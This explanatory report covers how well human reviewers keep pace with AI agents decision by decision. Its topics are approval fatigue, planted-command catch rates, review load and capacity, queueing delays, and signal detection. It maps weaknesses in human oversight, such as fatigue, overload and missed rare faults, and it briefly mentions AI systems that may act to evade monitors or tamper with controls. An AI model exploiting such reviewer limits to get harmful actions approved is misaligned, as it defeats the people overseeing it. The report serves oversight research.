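# Measuring whether human reviewers can keep pace with AI systems, decision by decision

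## What it means for a reviewer to keep pace with an AI system

In per-decision review, a human reviewer judges each action or output that an AI system proposes before it takes effect. This is one form of human oversight, which the European Union's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. It works only if the reviewer can judge the proposals properly as fast as they arrive.

Coding agents, AI systems that carry out tasks of many steps by taking actions such as editing files or running commands, are a familiar case. For a long time, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, showed developers an approval prompt by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Developers were supposed to read the request, then approve or refuse it. This meant a lot of clicking, and over time people stopped paying close attention to what they approved, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.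 Developers tired of the prompts could confine the agent to a sandbox, a sealed-off area where its tools can do little damage, or turn the prompts off and accept the risk. In August 2026, Anthropic changed the default on most plans to a classifier, a program that checks each action and blocks those that look harmful. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* gave one reason for the change, which was that users were approving 97% of the prompts.

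That number is weak evidence of poor reviewing. Anthropic itself thinks most prompts concern safe, routine commands. Suppose 3 commands in every 100 are harmful. A perfect reviewer refuses those three and approves 97%. A reviewer who refuses 3% of commands at random also approves 97%, but stops on average only 3% of the harmful ones. Distinguishing between these reviewers requires another measurement, and which one to use depends on what the reviewer is there to do.

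### Supervision before, during and after an action

A person can supervise an agent at three points. Before an action (the "human in the loop"), the agent waits for the person to review it and answer. During a run (the "human on the loop"), the agent carries on while the person watches and can interrupt. Afterwards (the "human after the loop"), the person inspects the logs or results and repairs what they still can. Real deployments mix these approaches. In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of a 2025 research seminar, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues describe a remote supervisor for a fleet of self-driving cars. The cars refer critical situations to the supervisor but make any decision that cannot wait themselves.

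The effect of slow review depends on when the review happens. Before an action, it delays the work, because the agent must wait for the reviewer's answer. In *Running auto mode in production*, an article for Anthropic, Vorwerck (2026) calls command-by-command review the bottleneck once sessions last hours or run in parallel. The obvious way for reviewers to speed up is to read less carefully.

During a run nothing waits. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, describe the failure as a mismatch of speeds, in which harm arrives sooner than a person can understand the situation and react. Supervision during a run can therefore prevent a harm only if

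time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time until the harm is done.

If an agent takes two seconds to delete a database and the supervisor needs ten to read the command, a stop button won't prevent the deletion.

Inspection afterwards allows more time, but it depends on the damage being reversible. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a bank, which can reverse a fraudulent transfer if it discovers the fraud in time. By contrast, nobody can recall a password once an agent has posted it in public.

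### Control and oversight

Manheim and Homewood distinguish "control" from "oversight", which people often use as synonyms. In their usage, control acts on the system itself, before or during its operation, to prevent a failure. Oversight either works at the level of policy and management or comes after the event. It finds and corrects failures and gives organisations a reason to avoid the next one. Oversight needs control to prevent harm. For example, an alarm that flags odd behaviour can't prevent harm unless somebody can then stop the system.

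Whether a reviewer's work counts as oversight or control depends partly on where one draws the system's boundary. Suppose a person at the end of an automated production line rejects faulty products. That person oversees the system from outside if the system is only the line, but acts as a control inside it if the system includes them. Manheim and Homewood let management choose the boundary, provided that management states its choice and the purpose of the supervision. Authors also use the terms differently. Langer and colleagues define human oversight as monitoring and intervening, typically while the system runs, to reduce risk sufficiently. This definition includes much of what Manheim and Homewood call control.

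In either vocabulary, per-decision review is an attempt at control, because the person stands between the proposal and its effect. But Manheim and Homewood warn that a person whose job is to approve a predetermined computation may supply only "a veneer of human oversight", and they hold that supervision of any kind depends on the ability to detect failures. A developer facing an approval prompt has the authority to refuse. Whether they would recognise a command they should refuse is an empirical question, and people can fail to do so in several ways.

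### Five human limits

Thinking speed is the number of proposals a person can read and understand in a given time. Some systems, such as a car's fuel injection (Manheim and Homewood's example), run too fast for anyone to supervise as they operate. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) states more generally that highly autonomous systems typically operate faster than people react. With coding agents, the difficulty comes more from running several sessions at once, because a developer who opens five sessions receives five streams of prompts and reads no faster than before.

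Proactivity is the habit of looking for problems without being prompted. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They felt confident but missed silent defects because they ran generic checks and did not generate the evidence that would have exposed a fault. An approval prompt does little to help, since it draws attention to only one action. People also adopt automation largely to free themselves for other tasks, which then compete with monitoring for their attention. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), an American research review, calls this the multitasking effect.

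Expertise is the knowledge needed to tell a good proposal from a bad one. Manheim and Homewood argue that real-time human oversight of changes to a large body of software is not meaningful, because even its developers often do not understand what a change will do. They add that further review can make up for a reviewer's slips, but not for a lack of understanding. Reviewers can also lose expertise by using the system they review. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists reduced practice and missing feedback among the causes. Lisanne Bainbridge counted this loss of expertise among the "ironies of automation" in 1983.

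Attention to detail is the ability to notice what is wrong in an item that the reviewer is competent to judge. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) describes an Anthropic study of 1,053 paid testers that replaced one approval prompt partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while the classifier would have blocked 89% of those actions. Anthropic was promoting the classifier at the time, and paid testers may have less to lose than developers guarding their own files, so the exact refusal rate may not carry over to ordinary work. But because the command was so plainly dangerous, ignorance is unlikely to explain most of the misses.

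Reliability means judging the same way every time, including late in a shift. In the same study, the share of dangerous commands that people caught fell to about 5% after 50 prompts, 9to5Mac reported. Tedium can have a similar effect when reviewers have little to approve. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), by Sarah Sterz, Kevin Baum and colleagues, describes a hypothetical person who monitors a fleet of autonomous vehicles on shifts so uneventful that no normal person could stay focused.

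Automation bias and approval fatigue are two well-known effects that apply across these limits. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it independently. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, explains that affected reviewers trust the output too much and stop maintaining their own understanding of the task. This can affect even a reviewer's first judgement of the day. Approval fatigue is the decline of scrutiny as approval prompts repeat. A catch rate (the share of harmful items that the reviewer stops) that starts high and then falls is therefore a sign of fatigue, while one that is low from the start is a sign of bias or of a reviewer who does not know what to look for.

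### Why the limits need separate measurements

Consider an agent that proposes 1,000 actions in a day, of which 20 are harmful, and three imaginary reviewers.

| Reviewer | Share of actions reviewed | Catch rate on those actions | Harmful actions stopped, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 100% | 5% | 1 |
| Careful | 10% | 95% | about 2 |
| Middling | 50% | 50% | 5 |

The fast reviewer has no backlog but stops almost nothing. The careful reviewer would pass nearly any test of skill but also stops almost nothing, because nine-tenths of the actions go unreviewed. A manager who measured only speed or only accuracy would think one of them was doing well. The fast reviewer needs fewer items or better evidence about each, while the careful one needs colleagues or a filter that picks out the actions worth reading.

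The arithmetic follows a simple metric that Manheim and Homewood suggest for situations where nothing better exists:

share of failures dealt with = coverage × detection × remediation

Coverage is the share of items that somebody examines. Detection is the share of bad items among those examined that the examiner recognises. Remediation is the share of recognised failures that somebody then prevents or repairs. The table assumes perfect remediation, which may not hold if nobody can roll back an action.

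Multiplying the three rates assumes that harmful actions are as common among the unread items as among the read ones. A good filter makes them more common among the read ones, so the reviewer stops more of them than the calculation predicts. If it puts 15 of the 20 harmful actions into the tenth that the careful reviewer reads, that reviewer stops about 14. Coverage also affects detection. If the careful reviewer had to read all 1,000 actions in the same hours, each would get a tenth of the time, and the 95% detection rate would probably fall. Detection rates that researchers obtain from unhurried people are therefore weak evidence of how well busy people detect harm. Reid and colleagues recommend inserting known failures into the stream of approvals. Where the correct answer is not known in advance, they recommend having people establish it with sufficient time and resources, then comparing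 it with what reviewers catch under the load of real deployment.

Detection also depends on several human limits, and the design of the test determines which of them it measures. A planted command that any developer would recognise as dangerous tests attention to detail, while a subtle flaw tests expertise as well. Planting similar items early and late in the day tests reliability. To test proactivity, the experimenter has to put the fault where no prompt points and see whether reviewers look there.

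### Which quantity would show that a person is in control

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, argues that supervising a system more capable than oneself is difficult and becomes harder as the gap widens, especially at machine scale and speed. For sufficiently powerful systems, the approach therefore uses AI as well as people for oversight.

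More than 100 researchers, officials and company staff from 13 countries met in May 2026 to agree on priorities for AI safety research, and they reached similar conclusions. They expect approval of every action to become impossible as agents take on longer chains of actions, and they favour human decisions at defined points, matched to the risk and reversibility of the agent's next action. They want monitoring tools that stay effective even when a system acts to evade them. They also want people to be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent through mechanisms it cannot tamper with. Developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, but the group is wary of this because nobody has verified that the overseeing systems are aligned with human intentions. The group therefore wants ways to verify such oversight, and research that estimates how likely several controls are to succeed in combination.

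AI help changes the reviewer's job but doesn't eliminate it. A developer who reads an AI supervisor's warnings instead of raw commands has far fewer items to review, but must now judge when the supervisor has missed something. This takes the same expertise and proactivity as before, and the developer sees less of the original evidence.

Sources broadly agree on what a reviewer needs. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) holds that approval is little more than a formality unless reviewers have usable evidence, enough time to weigh it, the authority to intervene and some way to change the result. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) asks organisations to assign oversight only if they also provide the time, training, authority and domain expertise that make intervention meaningful. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* gives a more philosophical list: the power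 to affect the outcome, access to the relevant facts, self-control, and the intention to do the job properly. The last is easy to overlook, but a prejudiced overseer of a university admissions system could have everything else on the list and use it to overturn fair decisions.

A reviewer might appear to meet all of these conditions and still let the dangerous command through. Numerical measures are scarcer than conditions. Manheim and Homewood consider metrics for meaningful oversight in many ways more rudimentary than those for generative AI models, which are themselves still changing quickly. Reid and colleagues propose that organisations track approvals per hour, the time spent on each item, how often reviewers override the system, and how many planted errors they detect, among other things. Most of these measures describe how the reviewer behaves, and only the detection of planted errors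 shows directly whether the reviewer stops anything bad.

How to measure whether a person controls an AI system is an open question. One plausible measure is the share of harmful actions that the person would stop, or reverse in time, at their actual workload. This share can't be calculated from ordinary logs, because a harmful action that nobody noticed looks the same there as a safe one. Testers can estimate it by planting harmful actions for the person to catch, but only for the kinds of harm they think to include.

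## Review load and capacity: how many decisions a reviewer can handle

How many harmful actions a person stops at their actual workload depends partly on how much time that workload leaves for each action. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes the limit as an inequality:

V × L ≤ C

The review load is V × L, where V is the number of items that arrive for review in a given period, such as an hour, and L is the reviewer time one item needs at the depth of review the institution requires. The review capacity, C, is the reviewer time available in the same period at that depth. Training, better tools and more staff can raise C, while fatigue can lower it.

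The coverage ratio, C/(VL), is capacity divided by load. If it is at least one, the reviewers have time for everything; otherwise, they must skip some items or give each one less time than it needs.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) measured how long people took to decide whether to approve an agent's actions. The median was 16.3 seconds with a conventional approval prompt and 38.6 seconds with a full log of what the agent had done. If a company's agents propose 1,000 actions an hour and each decision takes 16.3 seconds, the company needs about 4.5 reviewers working without breaks. At 38.6 seconds per decision, it needs about 10.7.

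If the company has only five reviewers and still gives them the full log, its coverage ratio is about 0.47. The team can either review fewer than half of the actions properly or spend 18 seconds on every action, which is hardly longer than people spent on the bare prompt.

Even 10.7 is probably too low, because load depends on the mean time per decision, and a few hard cases usually pull the mean above the median. The participants also made only 12 decisions each, in sessions of about 20 minutes, while a reviewer's shift lasts hours.

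A more serious weakness of the coverage ratio is that the institution chooses the "required depth". The company with five reviewers could raise its ratio from 0.47 to 1.1 by declaring the bare prompt sufficient. A ratio therefore means little unless the institution states the depth and has evidence that review at that depth catches faults. Naito suggests taking this evidence from operational records. For each type of task, the institution plots daily workload against errors such as missed defects and approvals that it later reversed. It then keeps the workload below the point where errors start to rise, and periodically plants known errors to check that reviewers still catch them.

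Without such checks, overload is easy to miss. Let V be the number of items reviewed, p the probability that an item is faulty, and d the probability that the reviewer detects the fault. On average, reviewers then catch V × p × d faults and miss V × p × (1 − d). If 2% of 1,000 items are faulty and reviewers detect half of the faults, they catch 10 and miss 10. Now suppose that volume doubles and the detection rate halves because each item gets half the time. The reviewers now miss 30 faults but still catch 10, so a manager who sees only the caught faults would notice no change.

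### When load grows faster than capacity

An institution that has enough reviewers today may not have enough in a few years. Naito assumes that load grows at a compound rate g, so that after t years it is (1 + g)^t times its starting value. Capacity grows linearly, because hiring and training add roughly the same amount each year. If a is the yearly addition as a share of the original capacity, capacity after t years is (1 + at) times its starting value. Finally, s is the initial slack, meaning starting capacity divided by starting load. Load catches up with capacity when

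(1 + g)^t = s(1 + at)

Taking logarithms of both sides shows why this must happen. The left side becomes t × ln(1 + g), a straight line, and the right side becomes ln(s) + ln(1 + at), a curve that starts higher but flattens over time. The line therefore eventually crosses the curve, exactly once. For example, if a team starts with twice the capacity it needs and adds 15% of its original size every year, a load that grows by 30% a year overtakes its capacity after about 4.7 years.

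Extra capacity delays this moment by surprisingly little. If load grows by 30% a year and capacity is otherwise constant, doubling capacity delays it by ln(2)/ln(1.3), or 2.6 years. Permanently cutting load by 95% has the same effect as multiplying capacity by 20, and delays it by 11.4 years. Slower growth helps more because it lengthens all the remaining time. Cutting growth from 30% to 15% a year makes the remaining time 1.9 times as long.

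The result changes if capacity also compounds. Suppose it grows at a rate h. Load then overtakes it only if g is greater than h, after

ln(s) / [ln(1 + g) − ln(1 + h)] years.

If review capacity starts at twice the load, and load grows 30% a year while capacity grows 20%, load reaches capacity after about 8.7 years. If both grow at 30%, it never does.

The main question is therefore whether review capacity can compound. This seems unlikely with human reviewers alone, because the number of trained people would have to grow as fast as the AI-assisted output. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) even give a reason to expect a decline. People become experts by doing routine junior work, so automating that work reduces the future supply of people who can check AI systems.

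Naito assumes, without proving it, that AI tools for reviewers bring a bounded improvement, like a one-off increase in staff. But if better tools let each reviewer handle 30% more items every year at the same depth, load growing at 30% a year would never catch up with capacity. The assumption is plausible as long as a person must read something about every item, because no tool can remove the time that reading takes.

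### How far the model applies

Naito calls the inequality an uncalibrated hypothesis about institutions, and the 30% growth rate is only an illustration. Some evidence suggests volume is rising. Scientists who adopted language models increased their preprint output by 24% to 89%, depending on field and background, but this was a single jump, not a yearly rate. Naito's simulations assume volume grows by 10% to 27% a year. There is no direct evidence on whether the time per item is also growing.

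The growth argument also applies only to fields where anyone can submit work, errors can cause severe harm, no mechanical check can establish that an item is correct, and a person or organisation is accountable for mistakes. Patent offices, courts and academic journals meet these conditions. A hospital whose fixed staff use AI for diagnosis does not, because the hospital controls its own caseload.

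By the same reasoning, the argument does not cover a company that reviews its own agents. The inequality still holds as arithmetic, but the company controls the growth in load because it decides how many agents to run. Catalini and colleagues offer an economic model of why companies might choose badly. In the model, the cost of automating a task keeps falling with the cost of computing, while the cost of verifying the result is bounded by human time. Companies then profit from deploying work that nobody has verified, and other people bear part of the risk. This is also theory, though it fits their account of the technology's early history, in which the first AI products to spread widely were chat, images and short pieces of code, which a person can check in seconds.

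### What takes up the reviewer's time

Naito divides the time per item, L, into sorting, judging and responding. Sorting means identifying what kind of statement an item contains and therefore which standard applies. For instance, a factual report should be true, while an inference need only be plausible. Judging means applying that standard to the item. Responding means doing what the judgement requires, such as drafting a reasoned rejection or writing a software patch.

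Naito thinks better AI shortens only the judging, and largely for a bad reason, since reviewers check less when errors are rare. Sorting takes as long as before because a general-purpose model can produce any kind of statement, unlike a thermometer, which produces only temperatures. Sorting may become slower if reviewers cannot tell where a text came from, but nobody has measured this. Responding also takes as long as before, and a more accurate model may create more of this work because reviewers accept more of its outputs and must follow up on them.

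The division suits a patent office better than an approval prompt. A coding agent's prompt already identifies the action, such as deleting a file, and the reviewer responds with a single click. The reviewer therefore spends nearly all of the time judging the action, and good tools may shorten that time without making the judgment careless. When Hossain and colleagues reorganised the same log around the consequences of the action, the median time fell from 38.6 to 33.2 seconds. That reduction would cut the staff needed in the example from 10.7 to 9.2.

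### Waiting for a reviewer

The inequality compares totals and ignores when the items arrive. Suppose that requests reach one reviewer at random times and that a decision takes 30 seconds on average. The reviewer's capacity is then 120 decisions an hour. Elementary queueing theory gives the mean time from a request's arrival to its decision:

mean time = 30 seconds / (1 − utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of the time that the reviewer is busy.

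| Requests per hour | Utilisation | Mean time from request to decision |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50% | 1 minute |
| 108 | 90% | 5 minutes |
| 114 | 95% | 10 minutes |

All three rows satisfy V × L ≤ C, yet six extra requests an hour double the delay from five minutes to ten. This happens because a reviewer can't use idle time from a quiet period to handle a later rush. They can clear a backlog only with spare capacity, which is six decisions an hour at 95% utilisation. At that rate, a burst of ten extra requests takes about an hour and 40 minutes to clear.

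Average capacity therefore overstates how many requests a reviewer can handle. If the agents can wait only two minutes on average, this reviewer can take 90 requests an hour, not 120.

The formula assumes that both arrival times and decision times vary a lot. But even if every decision took exactly 30 seconds, the mean time to an answer at 95% utilisation would still exceed five minutes. Sharing the work helps much more. Ten reviewers with a common queue and 90% utilisation would answer in about 50 seconds on average, because a request waits only when all ten are busy. However, the next free reviewer may know nothing about the task, whereas a developer usually knows what their own agent is meant to be doing. A developer with only a few sessions is also partly protected from long queues, because an agent that has stopped for approval can't send another request until it gets an answer.

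*SARC* (2026), a proposed design for governing AI agents, uses queueing theory to test whether human review is workable. The test compares the expected wait for a reviewer with the time in which the action could still be easily undone. If the wait is longer, the organisation must add reviewers, change the rule that sends actions to a person, or block that kind of action. The organisation therefore has to consider how many reviewers it has when it sets the escalation rate, the share of an agent's actions that go to a person. If no reviewer answers in time, the system denies the action, because approving it would remove human review whenever reviewers were busiest.

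Comparing the time limit with the average wait is too lenient, however. *SARC* gives the example of a purchase order of €50,000 or more, which a manager must approve within ten minutes. Suppose that one manager handles these orders at 30 seconds each and is busy 95% of the time. The mean time to a decision is ten minutes, but the times vary so much that about 37% of the orders would take longer, assuming that none left the queue early. At 90% utilisation, about 14% would still miss the deadline.

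The queueing formula also assumes that a tired reviewer decides as well as a fresh one. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who tires. The reviewer is perfectly reliable for a fixed number of reviews, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%. An automatic filter chose which of 125 deliberately difficult agent actions to send to this reviewer. When the reviewer tired after 25 reviews, 57% of the dangerous actions got through if the filter sent every action, compared with 42% if it sent 64% of all actions.

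Turan built the decline into the model rather than measuring it in people, so the exact numbers matter little. Real reviewers might tire more gradually, and they make mistakes even when fresh. But if people tire in roughly this way, an organisation needs to know how many decisions a reviewer can make before their judgement worsens, as well as how many they can make in a shift.

### Reading speed and output speed

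A reviewer needs at least enough time to read each item. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute*, combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute, with most between 175 and 300. These speeds are for ordinary reading, and close study may be slower. The reading researcher Carver put reading to learn at 200 words a minute and reading to memorise at 138, although Brysbaert doubts that people have such distinct speeds, apart from the difference between reading a text and scanning it.

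AI models write much faster than this. *Claude Fable 5.1*, by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, lists an output speed of 62.2 tokens a second for the Anthropic model of that name, released in September 2026. A token is a word or a piece of one. The firm's *GPT-6 Astra* equates a million tokens with about 1,500 A4 pages, or three-quarters of a word per token if a page holds 500 words. At that ratio, Claude Fable 5.1 writes about 2,800 words a minute, roughly 12 times as fast as an average adult reads, so twenty minutes of its output would take nearly four hours to read. Artificial Analysis measured OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at up to 54 tokens a second, or about ten times reading speed.

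Some models are faster still. The newer Claude Fable 5.2 has a mode that runs up to 2.5 times faster than normal, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. *DiffusionGemma breaks 1,000 tokens/second* reported that Google's experimental DiffusionGemma produces more than 1,000 tokens a second on a single chip. That rate is nearly 190 times human reading speed.

The number of reviewers each agent needs depends on the length of the material they have to read, so it isn't necessarily 12, or 190. Much of what a model writes is intermediate reasoning that nobody has to approve, and agents spend part of their time waiting for programs to run. People also read code differently from prose.

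Reading speed is more useful as a check on the reviewer's records. At 238 words a minute, a person can read about 65 words in 16.3 seconds and about 150 words in 38.6 seconds, with no time left to think. A 600-word explanation of a proposed action takes two and a half minutes to read once. If the log shows an approval after five seconds, the reviewer can't have read it all. But a prompt that stays open for five minutes doesn't prove that the reviewer read the explanation, since they may have been doing something else.

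### Capping the flow into review

If capacity can't keep up with load, an institution can limit the load it admits. Naito proposes a cap on total review time, for example 100 hours a week across all of a patent office's examiners. Examiners would take applications in order, review each one in full and carry unfinished work into the next week.

The institution also needs a way to decide what enters the queue. Judging each application's content at this point would use up the time the cap is meant to protect, and leaving that judgement to AI would reintroduce the risk of error. Naito therefore estimates the load from things a computer can count, such as an application's claims, pages and references. Limiting only the number of applications would encourage people to put more into each one, so V would stay constant while L rose.

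Ordinary applications enter the queue directly, but the applicant must wait before an unusually heavy application, or one beyond their personal allowance, can enter. In Naito's illustration, the applicant waits at an office that checks their identity. The wait is two hours multiplied by the ratio of the application's score to the threshold, so a score of eight times the threshold would mean 16 hours. An AI system can copy an application with little effort, but each copy subject to the wait would still take a verified person's time. Naito uses the scheme to show that an institution could slow the flow of applications without judging their content, but does not recommend it as it stands because it would most burden people with disabilities and those who live far from an office.

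The cap guarantees that examiners never work more than the set hours, but the queue can still grow long. If demand keeps compounding, the share that the institution can admit shrinks towards zero. In Naito's simulations, the full scheme delayed overload by a median of three years compared with strengthening supervision alone. Half of the demand still exceeded capacity by the tenth year, against 82% without the scheme. The advantage also disappeared in most runs if applicants learned to game the score within about six years. These results depend on assumed parameters, since nobody has tried the design. A more certain benefit is that people can see a queue and argue about it, whereas a decline in review quality may go unnoticed.

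A company could similarly cap its reviewers' load by pausing some of its own AI agents whenever their requests exceed what the reviewers can handle. This is easier to justify than a cap on patent applications, because pausing a company's own agent doesn't deny anyone access to a public institution. The excess actions still have to wait for review, because running them without it would reduce the reviewers' load but leave the people whom review is meant to protect at risk.

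### Whether better AI reduces the load

AI could be used to check AI, but Naito objects that a checker that is sometimes wrong needs checking too. A person who approves an action because the checker approved it, while remaining accountable for it, certifies something that no person has reviewed. Catalini and colleagues add that AI systems tend to share blind spots, so one system's approval of another can create false confidence.

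These objections are strong if a person must vouch for every decision. They are weaker if people only need to know how often the checker fails, because they can estimate that from a random sample. If one in every 1,000 actions the checker passes is harmful, people must review about 3,000 passed actions to have a 95% chance of including at least one harmful one. At 38.6 seconds each, this takes about 32 hours, and they must still recognise the harmful action when they see it. The sample size depends on the failure rate, not on the volume, so 3,000 is also enough for a checker that passes a million actions. Sampling can therefore avoid the problem of compound growth as long as the checker and the actions stay much the same, but a new model or a new kind of task requires a new sample. Sampling is also no longer per-decision review, since most harmful actions that the checker misses take effect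 before anyone sees them.

Naito argues that more accurate AI will not necessarily need less checking, because the error rate never reaches zero and growing volume can outweigh any improvement. If AI triples the number of applications to an agency while better screening halves the agency's error rate, harmful approvals rise by 50%. But if applications grew by only 50%, the same improvement in screening would reduce harmful approvals by 25%.

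A more accurate AI system can reduce harm even if it makes reviewers less attentive. Suppose harmful actions fall from 20 in every 1,000 to 2, and the reviewer's catch rate drops from 50% to 20% because there is so little to find. The reviewer then misses an average of 1.6 harmful actions instead of 10. But greater accuracy does not reduce the work of reviewing every decision. At 38.6 seconds per action, reviewing 1,000 actions an hour takes 10.7 reviewers, whether 20 of the actions are harmful or 2. The load falls only when somebody decides that certain actions no longer need a person's approval.

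## Detection and fatigue: how reliable each decision is

Reviewers who have enough time for every action can still decide wrongly. They may approve a harmful action or stop an acceptable one, so measuring their reliability requires both the catch rate, d, and the false-alarm rate, f. The catch rate is the share of harmful actions that the reviewer stops, and the false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable actions that the reviewer stops.

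A reviewer can catch every harmful action by refusing everything, or avoid all false alarms by approving everything, so neither measure is enough alone. Overall accuracy is also misleading, because harmful actions are usually rare. If 2% of actions are harmful, a reviewer who approves everything is right 98% of the time.

For V actions with prevalence p (the share that are harmful), the expected numbers of errors are

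missed harmful actions = V × p × (1 − d)

wrongly stopped actions = V × (1 − p) × f

Suppose 20 of 1,000 actions are harmful, and a reviewer catches 84% of the harmful actions but also refuses 16% of the harmless ones. On average, this reviewer misses about 3 harmful actions and wrongly refuses 157 harmless ones. Fewer than one in ten refusals is justified, and whoever depends on the agent would probably press the reviewer to refuse less. Even a much lower false-alarm rate causes trouble at scale. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) calculates that a rate of 1% produces 10,000 false alarms in a million harmless actions.

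### Sensitivity and threshold

A reviewer can raise the catch rate by getting better at recognising harm or just by refusing more often. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, separates the two. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes applying it to people who look for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs.

The theory assumes that each action gives the reviewer an impression of danger, weak or strong. Harmful actions give stronger impressions on average, but the two ranges overlap, so a harmless command that deletes a temporary folder may look worse than a disguised harmful one. The reviewer refuses an action when the impression exceeds a personal threshold.

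In the simplest version, the impressions from harmful and harmless actions form two bell curves of equal width. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between their peaks in standard deviations:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A catch rate of 84% with a false-alarm rate of 16% therefore gives a d′ of about 2. A reviewer who refuses at random has equal catch and false-alarm rates, so their d′ is zero.

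The threshold, c, has a similar formula, which *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives as

c = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

A threshold of zero lies midway between the two peaks. A positive threshold means that the reviewer wants more evidence before refusing. Three reviewers with the same sensitivity can have very different results on the 1,000 actions:

| Reviewer | d′ | c | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Harmful actions missed, out of 20 | Harmless actions stopped, out of 980 |
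|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 2 | 1 | 50% | 2.3% | 10 | 22 |
| Neutral | 2 | 0 | 84% | 16% | 3 | 157 |
| Strict | 2 | −1 | 98% | 50% | 0.5 | 490 |

Which threshold is best depends on the prevalence and on the cost of each error. Under the theory's assumptions, the cheapest threshold is

c = (1/d′) × ln[ (1 − p)/p × (cost of a false alarm)/(cost of a miss) ]

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad and 2% of actions are harmful, a reviewer with a d′ of 2 makes the fewest mistakes by setting the threshold at about 1.9, but then catches only 17% of the harmful actions. The neutral threshold becomes the best one if a miss is 49 times as bad as a false alarm. A reviewer who lets most harmful actions through may therefore be responding sensibly to the wrong incentives, for instance because colleagues complain about every needless refusal and nobody notices the misses.

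The two measures also help explain a decline over a shift. Suppose a reviewer's catch rate falls from 84% to 50%. If the false-alarm rate has fallen from 16% to 2.3%, sensitivity is unchanged and the reviewer has only become more lenient. If the false-alarm rate is still 16%, sensitivity has halved, and being stricter would mostly add false alarms.

In Anthropic's figures for Claude Code, testers refused 13.6% of the planted dangerous commands, while users in general refuse about 3% of prompts. If the testers also refused 3% of harmless prompts, their d′ was roughly 0.8 and their threshold roughly 1.5, which would mean they were both poor at telling dangerous commands from safe ones and reluctant to refuse. But these figures are averages, and a few careful readers among many people who read nothing could produce the same results.

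A single d′ also averages over kinds of harm. A developer might almost always recognise a command that deletes a database but be unable to spot a subtle security flaw.

### Why people miss rare faults

Halving the prevalence of errors halves the number missed only if the catch rate stays the same, and experiments on visual search suggest that this rate falls as errors become rarer. In visual search, people look for a target among other objects, such as a weapon in an X-ray image of a bag. When the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reduced the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, the share of targets that people missed rose from 7% to 30%, as *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts. Later studies found this prevalence effect in trained radiologists, airport screeners and drivers watching for hazards, according to *Reducing the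 low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out whether sensitivity or the threshold changes when targets are rare. The threshold was higher by 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, while sensitivity did not change significantly. People could apparently distinguish rare targets as well as common ones but wanted more evidence before reporting one. Professionals showed no reliable advantage over novices.

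The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which may mean that journals published mainly the striking results. Caruso and colleagues also had usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that qualified.

The threshold also rose more when experimenters told people after each image whether they had answered correctly. When targets are rare, people learn from nearly all of this feedback that there was nothing to find. Someone who approves an agent's commands seldom learns after each decision whether it was right, so their threshold may rise less than in experiments with constant feedback. In some classification tasks without feedback, the effect even reverses, and people begin to count milder cases as members of a category that has become rare. Judging a command is arguably closer to classification than to searching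 an image, so it is risky to apply the numbers from image searches to command approval.

Some evidence comes from classification, however. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) tested people who label data for AI systems that detect rare events. As these events became more common, the labellers missed fewer of them and raised more false alarms, as in visual search.

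The same study also tried combining several labellers' judgements. This reduced most errors, but not the misses in one experiment where only 10% of cases were positive. Individual labellers in that experiment missed more than half of the positive cases, and a majority vote makes an error more common when individuals make it more than half the time. If three independent reviewers each miss 60% of harmful actions, their majority misses 65%. Requiring all three to approve an action would reduce the misses to 22%, but if each reviewer wrongly flags 2% of harmless actions, the team would wrongly flag nearly 6%. Real reviewers tend to overlook the same things, so the gain would probably be smaller.

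A recent experiment suggests a different explanation for the prevalence effect, mind wandering. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls on 1,420 screens. The T appeared on 10% of screens for some participants and 50% for others. After a quarter of the screens, the experimenters asked whether the participant had been thinking about something else. People missed more targets when their minds wandered, and once the analysis accounted for this, prevalence added little.

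Mind wandering also made people less accurate on screens without a target, which looks more like a loss of sensitivity than a higher threshold. This conflicts with the combined evidence, perhaps partly because Dewis and colleagues gave no feedback, and Caruso and colleagues found smaller threshold shifts without feedback. Dewis and colleagues conclude only that mind wandering explains much of the effect. If mind wandering matters as much for approval prompts, telling reviewers to be stricter won't solve the problem, because a distracted reviewer has not taken in the command they are asked to approve.

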